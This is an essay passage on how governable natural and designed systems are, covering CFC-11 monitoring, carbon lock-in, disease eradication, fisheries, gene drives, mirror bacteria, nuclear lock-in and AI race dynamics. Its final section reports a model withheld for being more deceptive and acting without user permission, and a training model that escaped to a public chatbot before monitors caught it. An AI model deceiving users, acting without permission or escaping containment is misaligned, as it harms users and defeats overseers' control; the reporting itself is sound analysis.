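emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount in the air / lifetime

Suppose the air holds 5.2 million tonnes of CFC-11, with an average lifetime of 52 years. Sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 55,000, perhaps from old refrigerators and insulation. If it later falls by only 32,000 tonnes a year, emissions have risen to 68,000. Montzka and his colleagues found a real increase of about this size, 13,000 tonnes a year or roughly 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

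Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly around two provinces. China increased enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

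In this case, a natural system made cheating easier to detect. A factory owner can falsify accounts or turn inspectors away, but cannot stop the wind from carrying gas to a monitoring station in another country. Air samples cannot, however, show how many warheads a state has in storage.

The method took years to reveal the new production, and there were too few stations to locate all of it. It worked as well as it did because CFC-11 is artificial and has no natural source, so any unexplained amount had to come from people. CO2 is much harder to trace because land and sea release and absorb roughly 20 times as much each year as people emit from fossil fuels.

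### Carbon lock-in

Fossil fuels have been harder to replace than CFCs partly because so much else depends on them. In *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that technologies and institutions develop together and help keep each other in place, which he called carbon lock-in. As more people bought petrol cars, companies made them more cheaply, filling stations spread, and governments set up highway departments and trained road engineers. Each step made petrol cars more attractive than unfamiliar alternatives. Unruh expected lock-in to continue even when people knew about the damage and had a better technology available.

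Existing equipment also has a financial advantage. Suppose a new coal plant would produce electricity for $70 a megawatt-hour, including the cost of building it, and a new solar farm would do so for $40. Nobody would build the coal plant. But if an existing coal plant costs $30 a megawatt-hour to run, its owner will keep it open. A coal plant emits about a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so in this example a charge of more than $10 a tonne would make replacement worthwhile. The owner, workers and customers may all oppose that charge.

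Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, estimated that the power stations, factories, vehicles and other equipment already in use would emit 658 billion tonnes of CO2 if run for their normal lifetimes. At UNEP's rate of 0.1°C for every 200 billion tonnes, that is about 0.3°C of further warming. The atmosphere makes this warming last, but the emissions are committed only because people are reluctant to scrap working machines.

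Lock-in can end. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal plant in 2024. Solar capacity worldwide has grown seven times faster than forecasters expected in 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. But lock-in still weakens the comparative form of the design claim, because a system that people designed can become harder to change as more people come to depend on it.

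### People inside the systems they change

In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) rejects the idea that people stand outside either nature or technology. He prefers the word "intravention" to "intervention", which suggests an outside force acting on a separate object. In his account, people belong to the natural and technological processes they try to change, and those processes change them in return. He regards both global warming and AI as products of intravention. Burning fossil fuels warms the planet and alters where people can live, and AI is beginning to change how people use language.

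He also contrasts a "small world" of risks that people can calculate with a "large world" of uncertainty that they cannot, and places both technology and the climate in the large world. He argues that nobody can reliably predict future inventions, because anyone who knew enough to predict one could probably develop it straight away. He similarly doubts Nordhaus's models, citing the economist Martin Weitzman's warning that the greatest danger lies in unlikely extremes, not average outcomes. If Weitzman was right, the $12 billion estimate of Kyoto's benefits was far too precise.

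Katzenstein's argument weakens the usual contrast between a natural climate and artificial technology. The climate now depends partly on the technology people build, and people have come to depend on that technology, as carbon lock-in illustrates. But people can be entangled with two systems and still find one easier to steer. His account doesn't identify which is easier, or explain why the same countries phased out CFCs but not coal.

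Katzenstein may also overstate how much is unknowable. Scientists can estimate how much of today's CO2 will remain in the atmosphere in a century far better than they can predict next year's energy policy. He quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who says that she knows the physical laws every air molecule must obey but knows no equivalent for human beings, and who calls people the greatest uncertainty in climate change. By her distinction, the atmosphere and a coal boiler both obey known laws, and the people who decide whether to keep the boiler running are the unpredictable part.

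## Can living systems be governed, whether wild or engineered?

People have eradicated two viruses that nobody designed, yet scientists fear that one kind of engineered bacterium would be impossible to control if it escaped. Living things are a good test of whether governability depends on human design because they are made of similar material but differ in how much of them humans designed. They range from wild cod, which nobody designed, to organisms that could exist only if somebody built them.

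### Two viruses that people eradicated

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. In 1959, the World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to eradicate it, but made slow progress until it began a more intensive campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

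*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* attributes this success largely to features of the virus and its vaccine. The virus infected only humans, so it could not survive in animals and return later. It did not persist in people who had recovered, and its rash was easy to recognise. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection and left a visible skin reaction, so even untrained staff could see that the vaccination had worked.

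These features made ring vaccination possible. Health workers isolated each patient, then traced the patient's contacts and vaccinated them before they could pass the virus on. They had time because patients were rarely contagious before they looked ill, and the vaccine could still protect someone a few days after exposure.

In eastern Nigeria in 1966 and 1967, a team led by the American doctor William Foege stopped a smallpox outbreak by vaccinating around the known cases, although fewer than half of the people in the area had been vaccinated. Mass vaccination alone would have required far more coverage. If each patient infects five others in a population without immunity, the disease dies out only when more than 1 − 1/5 = 80% of people are immune.

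People redesigned the smallpox vaccine without redesigning the virus. Until the 1960s, the vaccine was usually a liquid that heat ruined within days. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes a freeze-dried version that lasted at least a month at 37°C, so vaccinators could carry it to villages without refrigerators. Human design improved the governing system's tools, which is possible whether or not anyone designed the system being governed.

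Rinderpest, a cattle disease that caused famines in Africa in the 1890s, is the only viral disease besides smallpox that people have eradicated. The last known cases were in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the world free of it in 2011. *Eradicating the Scourge of Peste Des Petits Ruminants from the World* lists features the two diseases shared, including a short infectious period, no long-term carriers and a vaccine that worked after one dose. Wild buffalo could catch rinderpest, but it did not persist among them for long without cattle. An earlier African campaign had nearly eliminated the disease by the late 1970s, but governments relaxed their efforts too soon and it spread across the continent again.

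Measles has some of the same features, including the lack of an animal reservoir and a good vaccine, which has existed since the 1960s. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* attributes its survival to a lack of will to use the vaccine. That is only part of the explanation, because measles is also much harder to stop. One patient can infect 12 to 18 others, often before the rash appears, so 92–94% of people need to be immune.

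Even the campaign to eradicate smallpox came close to failing. Donald Henderson, who led it for the WHO, recalls in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* that success "hung in the balance on many occasions", and that wars, floods, refugees and obstructive officials could each have stopped it. The virus had traits that made eradication possible, but people still had to organise the work under bad conditions.

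Laboratories have been harder to make safe. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of the disease after it escaped from a university laboratory. One laboratory in the United States and one in Russia still hold the virus. *Progression of Pathogenic Events in Cynomolgus Macaques Infected with Variola Virus* notes that the Soviet Union developed it as a weapon, and that most people are susceptible again because routine vaccination ended.

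### What fisheries management has achieved

Fisheries, where much of governability theory began, pose a different problem because people want the fish to survive and also want to keep eating them. Managers can balance these aims well. In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Ray Hilborn and colleagues used scientific assessments covering about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, the assessed stocks were growing and had reached the levels that managers usually aim for.

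Hilborn's team also compared countries by how intensively they managed their fisheries, using an index that combined experts' answers to questions about matters such as research, management and enforcement. Stocks were generally in better condition where the index was high. In regions with less developed management, fishing pressure was on average three times as high and fish were half as abundant.

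This is encouraging evidence that people can govern a system no one designed, but it does not show how much of the difference is due to management. Countries that can afford scientists and patrol boats can also afford to pay fishers to stay in port. The better-managed waters may differ in other ways too.

The other half of the catch is a larger gap in the evidence. Countries that assess their fish are usually those that manage them, so the average for assessed stocks is a poor guide to the rest. *Developing a frame of reference for fisheries management and conservation interventions* found no reliable assessment of hilsa, a kind of shad, in the waters of Bangladesh. In China, the world's largest producer of marine fish, coastal stocks declined for decades because the government did not limit catches, according to *Stock Assessment of the Commercial Small Pelagic Fishes in the Beibu Gulf*.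 The government has since introduced summer closures and targets for reducing the catch.

Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) object in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* that even the result for assessed stocks depends on how one averages them. Suppose one stock is at 180% of its target and another at 40%. The ordinary average is 110%, which looks like success, although one of the two stocks is badly depleted. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high values, is only 85%.

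Counting stocks avoids this problem. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reviewed 2,570 marine stocks in 2025 and classed 35.5% as overfished. About 93% of stocks in the northeast Pacific were sustainably fished, compared with 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Nobody designed the fish in any of these waters, so the gap must come from differences in the ecosystems, the people who fish them or how governments manage fishing.

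As Jentoft noted, managers have to influence the fish through people. In *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, Melnychuk, Banobi and Hilborn (2013) examined six tactics used to manage bottom-dwelling fish off western North America: rules that tie catches to the state of the stock, seasonal closures, marine reserves, limits on accidental catches, individual quotas and fishing gear restrictions.

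Managers can still be disastrously wrong about how many fish there are. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles off Newfoundland and set quotas meant to limit the catch to about a fifth of the cod each year. Scientists estimated the stock partly from how much trawlers caught per hour. That rate stayed high as the cod declined, because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups and crews got better at finding them.

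In a hypothetical fishery, managers believe there are 1 million tonnes of cod and set a quota of a fifth, or 200,000 tonnes. If there are really only 400,000 tonnes, that quota takes half the fish.

Canada closed the cod fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted until 2024. The new commercial quota was 18,000 tonnes, compared with a catch of around 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Unusually cold water may have contributed to the collapse, but quotas based on bad estimates had left the cod vulnerable to it.

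### When control makes an ecosystem fragile

In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996), the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe argued that managers can weaken an ecosystem by successfully suppressing its natural variation. In their account, an agency first reduces unwelcome variation, such as fires, floods or insect outbreaks. Because this works, people invest in the area and come to expect stability, while the agency concentrates on doing the same thing more cheaply. Meanwhile the ecosystem loses its capacity to absorb shocks, so the next unavoidable one does far more damage.

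In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a rule that crews should put out every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. In the dry pine forests of the Southwest, frequent small fires had burned grass, needles and saplings but left most large trees alive. Without those fires, young trees filled the gaps, and flames could climb them into the treetops.

Suppose a forest builds up one unit of fuel each year, and small fires used to clear it every ten years. After 40 years of successful firefighting, the first fire to escape has up to 40 units to burn instead of about ten. An agency that measured success by the area burned would have had an excellent record for those 40 years, while its policy made the forest more dangerous.

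Firefighting also affects which fires remain. Crews can usually stop a fire on a cool, damp day, so the fires that escape mostly start in hot, windy weather. Mark Kreider and colleagues simulated this in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation* (2024) and found that this selection makes the average fire more severe, even without counting the extra fuel.

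The argument does not fit every forest. Yellowstone's lodgepole pines naturally burn in severe fires a century or more apart, so a few decades of suppression changed them less. A warmer, drier climate also makes fires worse. Holling and Meffe also did not show that people cannot govern ecosystems. Managers can light small fires in mild weather or let some natural ones burn, aiming to keep variation within an acceptable range rather than eliminate it. The Forest Service dropped its 10 a.m. rule in the 1970s, though crews still put out most fires quickly.

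Fisheries researchers took their warning seriously. Song and colleagues trace the interest in governability partly to doubts about command-and-control management by central governments. But the smallpox campaign relied heavily on that kind of management. It could aim to eradicate the virus because nobody wanted it or depended on it for anything, whereas forests need the fire that a forest agency might try to eliminate.

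### Gene drives

Breeders have shaped living things for thousands of years, but most of their creations do poorly in the wild. A gene drive is a genetic change that people design to spread through wild populations. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a gene drive raises that share, in some cases to nearly all. Researchers hope to use gene drives to make malaria-carrying mosquitoes infertile or unable to transmit the parasite.

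The simplest case assumes that a drive is inherited perfectly, does its carriers no harm and enters a population that mates at random. Let p be the share of eggs and sperm that carry it. An animal fails to pass the drive on only if it received it from neither parent, which has a probability of (1 − p)². In the next generation, the share is therefore

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²

The table follows a drive that starts at 1%.

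| Generations | Ordinary harmless gene | Gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |

Mosquitoes can go through eight generations in less than a year. Real gene drives spread less reliably, because they can harm their carriers and some animals develop resistance. Even so, Charleston Noble and colleagues concluded from models in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (2018) that a few escaped animals could spread a standard drive to most connected populations of the species.

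One of those researchers, Kevin Esvelt, helped propose such drives and later argued for self-limiting versions. In a daisy-chain drive, designers split the system into a series of parts, and each lower part spreads only while the part above it is present. The top part passes to half the offspring, like an ordinary gene. As natural selection removes it, the part below stops spreading, and eventually the whole chain runs out. Designers can also build a threshold drive, which spreads only if it starts in a large enough share of the population. A few migrants would not establish it in a neighboring population, and people could reverse a release by adding enough wild animals.

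These are good examples of design for governability, but they rest mainly on models and laboratory work. The parts of a daisy chain might recombine into something that keeps spreading by itself. A threshold depends on how many animals migrate and on how much the drive harms its carriers, and that harm may differ between a cage and a rainforest. Even a drive that stays within one country could affect other species there. Designers cannot fully test any of this without a release.

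Governments can change course much more easily when a genetic modification does not spread by itself. In August 2025 the research project Target Malaria released mosquitoes in Burkina Faso that were genetically modified but carried no gene drive. Less than two weeks later, the government ordered the project to stop. With no further releases, the modification should gradually disappear from the wild population. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, the order would have come too late to stop the modification from spreading.

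No country can decide alone about an animal that crosses borders. Members of the UN biodiversity treaty, which the United States has never joined, set up an expert group on synthetic biology in 2014. Another group examined risks in 2019, including those from gene drives. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) reports that countries disagreed about how strict the controls should be. In October 2026, they adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*.

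### After an organism escapes

A company can quickly lose control of a living product. Scotts, an American company, modified creeping bentgrass for golf courses to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. During field trials in Oregon in 2003, its pollen travelled up to 21 km. The grass later became established along irrigation canals in Oregon and Idaho.

Everyone knew that Scotts had made the grass, and the company had a full description of the genetic change. The US Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007, and the company agreed not to sell the grass. Neither the fine nor the description removed the plants. The consequences have been modest because the grass is a nuisance and not a threat to life, but the case shows that a regulator can punish an organism's designer and still have no way to recall the organism.

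People sometimes remove an established invasive organism. An African mosquito that spreads malaria reached Brazil around 1930 and caused a severe epidemic, but a house-to-house campaign had eradicated it there by 1940. The campaign could succeed because the mosquito bred close to people's homes and had spread through only part of the country. An organism without these weaknesses is much harder to remove, whether it came from a laboratory or another continent.

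### Why scientists oppose creating mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would be a far more serious case, though nobody has made any. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse every such molecule. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so mirror life could come from existing life only if somebody deliberately created it.

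In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to make. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules and might barely respond to the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also struggle with reversed molecules. The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

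Adamala and colleagues think it would not be enough to make the bacterium depend on a substance that exists only in laboratories. Evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and other people could remove it or build a version without it, much as users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight AI model. Even a bacterium that its designers kept safe would show other people that one could be built.

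People trying to eradicate a released mirror bacterium would have almost none of the advantages they had against smallpox. The bacterium might have many host species, and no vaccine would exist at the start. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes new treatments for people as possible but extremely difficult to develop and distribute, and says that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

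The likelihood of any of this is uncertain. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the technical report behind the warning uses words such as "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. Testing this directly would require making the organism. *Microbial Primer* suggests safer, indirect research, such as studying which natural defences depend on the handedness of molecules.

Restraint can be justified without a high probability of disaster, because the expected benefits of mirror bacteria are small. Mirror molecules could be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make them without the bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) conclude in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that the molecules are worth pursuing, but that the risks of the organisms far outweigh the benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, gives more weight to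 the knowledge and industries that the research might produce.

### Acting before the first one exists

Mirror life does not exist, but governments and scientific bodies have responded quickly to the prospect of it, mostly with advice. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear red lines and a global forum. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary moratorium and that no binding global ban exists.

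The United States has gone further. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The policy only encourages institutions that receive no federal money to follow similar procedures, though refusing could affect their chances of getting federal money later. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous research of this kind in the United States would require further legislation.

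*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that prevention has to begin before anyone creates the first mirror organism. Regulators often watch for early harm and tighten the rules as they learn. With mirror life, there may be few reliable warnings, and containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. By contrast, Canada could still close its cod fishery after discovering its mistake, although the fish took decades to recover.

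Conditions for governing mirror bacteria are unusually favourable before anyone has made one. Making one would require large investments and major technical advances, so there are few laboratories to watch. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might succeed in 10 to 30 years. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Few people have a comparable reason to want mirror bacteria, though Kalra and colleagues warn that someone might wrongly believe the bacteria would make a controllable weapon.

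These advantages hold because the organism does not exist yet, and they would largely disappear after a release. Its makers would still have the full genetic sequence, but they could not edit the copies already growing in soil or in animals. Those copies would also evolve, so the original design would describe them less accurately over time.

Scientists still disagree about where research should stop. A ban on only the finished organism might come too late, because the last steps could be quick once the components exist, but banning the earliest steps would block useful drug research. The expert roundtable in the UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025) recommended distinguishing individual mirror molecules from anything that can replicate itself. Adamala and colleagues would stop earlier, before anyone makes a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, so that anyone trying to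 create the organism would still face several difficult and expensive steps.

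## Are the makers free to choose differently?

Scientists can renounce mirror bacteria without giving up much, because few people would gain from making them. Governments and companies would give up much more by renouncing nuclear weapons or AI, especially if their rivals carried on. The design claim assumes that people who chose one technology could have chosen another. Technological determinists at least partly disagree, arguing that technologies develop along paths that people have little power to change.

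### How competition selects technologies

Few people call themselves technological determinists. The political scientist Allan Dafoe noted in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that critics mostly use the term to dismiss other people's arguments. Some older writers had described technology as a force with a will of its own. The historians and sociologists who reacted against them, known as constructivists, studied closely how inventions came about and found people arguing over rival designs, often without knowing which would succeed.

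Dafoe thinks the two schools describe different scales. In his own theory, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, groups adopt technologies for many reasons, but some technologies make a group richer or stronger in war. Other groups then have to copy that group or risk losing their resources to it. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises the theory, everyone may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a time, while competition still constrains what happens on a large scale.

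Suppose two countries have equal economies, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 1% to 2% a year while the other rejects it. After a year, the adopter is only 1% richer. After a century it is about 2.7 times as rich (1.02^100/1.01^100), and after two centuries about seven times. The rejection would look like a free choice to a historian of the first decade, but a historian of the whole period might see a country heading for defeat.

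Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he says they gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. That is too strong, because peasants kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from animals, as the historian David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009). But Japan did fall far behind in military technology, and it could not turn Commodore Matthew Perry away when he arrived with American steamships in 1853 to demand trade. Within 15 years the shogun had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

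The theory applies only when the technology gives its users a real advantage, rivals can exploit that advantage, and enough time passes. The sea protected Japan for two centuries, but a kingdom on the Asian steppe could not have expected such protection. Dafoe also accepts that military competition is much weaker than it used to be. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe replied that the fear of falling behind an adversary can still push governments to reform.

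That reply makes the theory harder to test. If leaders adopt a technology because they expect competition, a war or bankruptcy may never occur, and an observer could equally attribute the decision to their belief in capitalism or national greatness. Dafoe acknowledges this problem, which is why he values the Japanese case, where the outside pressure was obvious.

### Technologies that people have refused

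Constructivists can point to technologies that people have given up or restricted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued in *War and Technology* (2016) that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the pressures behind them.

The United States chose to give up biological weapons, although its main rival kept them. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the country's offensive programme and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, although no treaty required this. An international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous programme, but the United States did not restart its own. The United States could give them up because it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle.

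Biologists have also restrained themselves. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Laboratories competing for prizes and patents largely complied. The pause lasted only until early 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules.

Limits on embryo research have lasted much longer. After the first IVF baby was born in 1978, a British committee proposed banning experiments on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament made this law in 1990. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review of three books on governing technology, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes that fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, which makes it easier to agree where to stop. The rule also barely restricted researchers at first, because they could not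 keep embryos alive for that long. When two teams came close to the limit in 2016, they ended their experiments to comply.

These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever they can. They are less of a problem for Dafoe, because nobody in them gave up a large and lasting advantage over a rival.

A better argument against determinism is that people also make the rules of competition. In *Power and Progress* (2023), which Chesterman reviews, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson calculate that an American company pays only a fifth as much tax when it buys equipment or software as when it hires people to do the same tasks. Companies that automate therefore owe part of their advantage to Congress, and a different tax code would favour different machines. Governments have considerable freedom to shape technologies that companies compete to sell, but less when they are competing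 with other governments to own the technology.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even makers who face no competition may miss their chance to choose. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

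The dilemma puts a time limit on the design claim. Redesign can prevent a harm only if people understand the harm before redesign becomes too costly. Companies could still replace CFCs when chemists discovered the danger, but the internet's core protocols had become too costly to redesign by the time people understood the harm. The weak form of the design claim is true of these protocols, since somebody could once have made them easier to govern, but that is little help to a regulator today.

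However, people sometimes know of a danger early but lack the power to stop it. Public health experts warned in 1925 that lead in petrol would poison people, but they could not stop companies from selling it. Drivers could still buy it in at least one country until 2021.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could later reverse, and did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Chesterman agrees that this approach is more promising than trying to predict every risk, but warns that it can mean acting too late. The approach suits a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers much better than a gene drive or an open-weight model, which nobody can take back after release.

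Countries that need to act together face another version of the dilemma. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that uncertainty and differences in countries' capacities prevent strong agreements while a technology is new. These obstacles shrink with time, but the technology also becomes more locked in.

### How the bomb became locked in

Nuclear weapons went from new to entrenched within a few years. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, gives two reasons why people adopted them and have been unable to get rid of them. "Macrosecuritisation" means getting people to treat something as a threat to all humanity that justifies extraordinary measures.

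After the Second World War, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The Baruch Plan failed. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their alliances and defence plans around the bomb, so giving it up had become hard.

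The other reason is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but would make the next one far worse. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year. The risk is then about 2% over a president's four-year term and about 39% over a century. The president's own generation gets most of the benefit, while most of the expected harm falls on later generations and other countries. Every later president faces the same choice until the war happens.

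Voters do little to correct this. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said there is a sizeable chance they will die in a nuclear war, but most do not name nuclear war among their country's biggest problems. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) attributes this kind of neglect to psychological biases. The 2026 article adds that even people without such biases might keep the bomb if they cared mainly about themselves.

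Carbon lock-in comes largely from the cost of replacing equipment that still works. A government, by contrast, could dismantle its warheads fairly cheaply, but it would lose the protection it thinks they provide.

The self-interest argument is the more convincing of the two. Earlier agreement about the danger might not have changed much, because American and Soviet leaders understood it well by the 1980s and still kept tens of thousands of warheads. The kind of rivalry Dafoe describes may be enough to explain why both countries built the bomb.

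According to the article, climate engineering is likely to follow a similar pattern. If governments sprayed sulphates into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, they could go on emitting greenhouse gases without feeling the full effects. The spraying might continue safely for decades, but if a war or pandemic interrupted it, temperatures could rise sharply.

It is more cautious about AI. Many people expect the danger to pass once researchers learn to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend. The risk could persist if that work never quite ends, or if a solution later stops working. Each year, the risk might look small compared with the profits from the next model. AI still differs from nuclear weapons, which people keep because they think the weapons prevent a disaster. AI does not yet have a comparable role, but the comparison will become stronger if governments come to depend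 on AI for their defence.

### Would a developer that slowed down fall behind?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI's makers have less choice than the makers of earlier weapons had. Armies can achieve most of their aims without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but AI has no substitute in either war or business. A country that resisted the military pressure to continue would still face the economic pressure, and vice versa. The paper claims that anyone who shows restraint falls irreversibly behind.

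"Irreversibly" is too strong. Chinese developers trail American ones by about half a year, partly because copying is cheaper than going first, so a developer that paused for a few months could probably catch up. The claim would be more plausible if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead became a large one.

Some people think that such a lead would be decisive, and that this is a reason to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts their premise for the sake of argument but concludes that it is a reason not to race. If the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could overpower all the others, its rivals would have every reason to stop it by threats or force before it succeeded, so the race would be extremely dangerous even for the leader. But this danger is a reason for restraint only if both sides believe it is real and can tell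 whether the other is complying.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. In one version the maximum risk was 60%, so a player who chose the unsafe option half the time had a 30% risk. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

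Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The other player's choices mattered more. When players were level and had just chosen safely, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied their odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only just significant in one analysis and not significant in another.

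Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the results need to be replicated. Every pair was also in a race, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Still, the pattern leaves room for choice, because people who respond to a rival's recklessness may also respond to caution. Players in the experiment were more likely to switch to safe development after the other player had chosen it.

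### What AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack on Hugging Face in July | Paused much of its model development | Work resumed after two weeks |
| 7 August | Slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking abilities | Released it on 3 September |
| After an incident on 20 September | Stopped training and testing its most powerful models | The halt was to last until it had added precautions |
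| 28 September | Cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that developers have some freedom. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorised actions. No regulator ordered the company to cancel the release, and a competitor could have used the delay to win customers.

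But OpenAI did not give up much. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell, and a successor to the cancelled model came out in November, as Zvi noted in *AI #195* (2026). Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with more safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It then released the model with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). These decisions show that a leading company can delay a model for weeks or months, but not that it could stop for years while others continued.

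The two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack, which Seetharaman reported, and the halt in September were responses to accidents. In September, a model in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A company has a strong commercial reason to stop when it is losing control of its own product, so these pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than the cancelled release.

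Anthropic's experience suggests instead that competition limits the choice. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones. That November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision as a reason to call Anthropic unsafe (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The decision fits Dafoe's theory closely, since a company that had promised to act on its own concluded that competition made the promise unwise. But Anthropic made that judgement itself, without having tried a long pause and lost its position. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how far competitive pressure constrains a company and how far it serves as an excuse.

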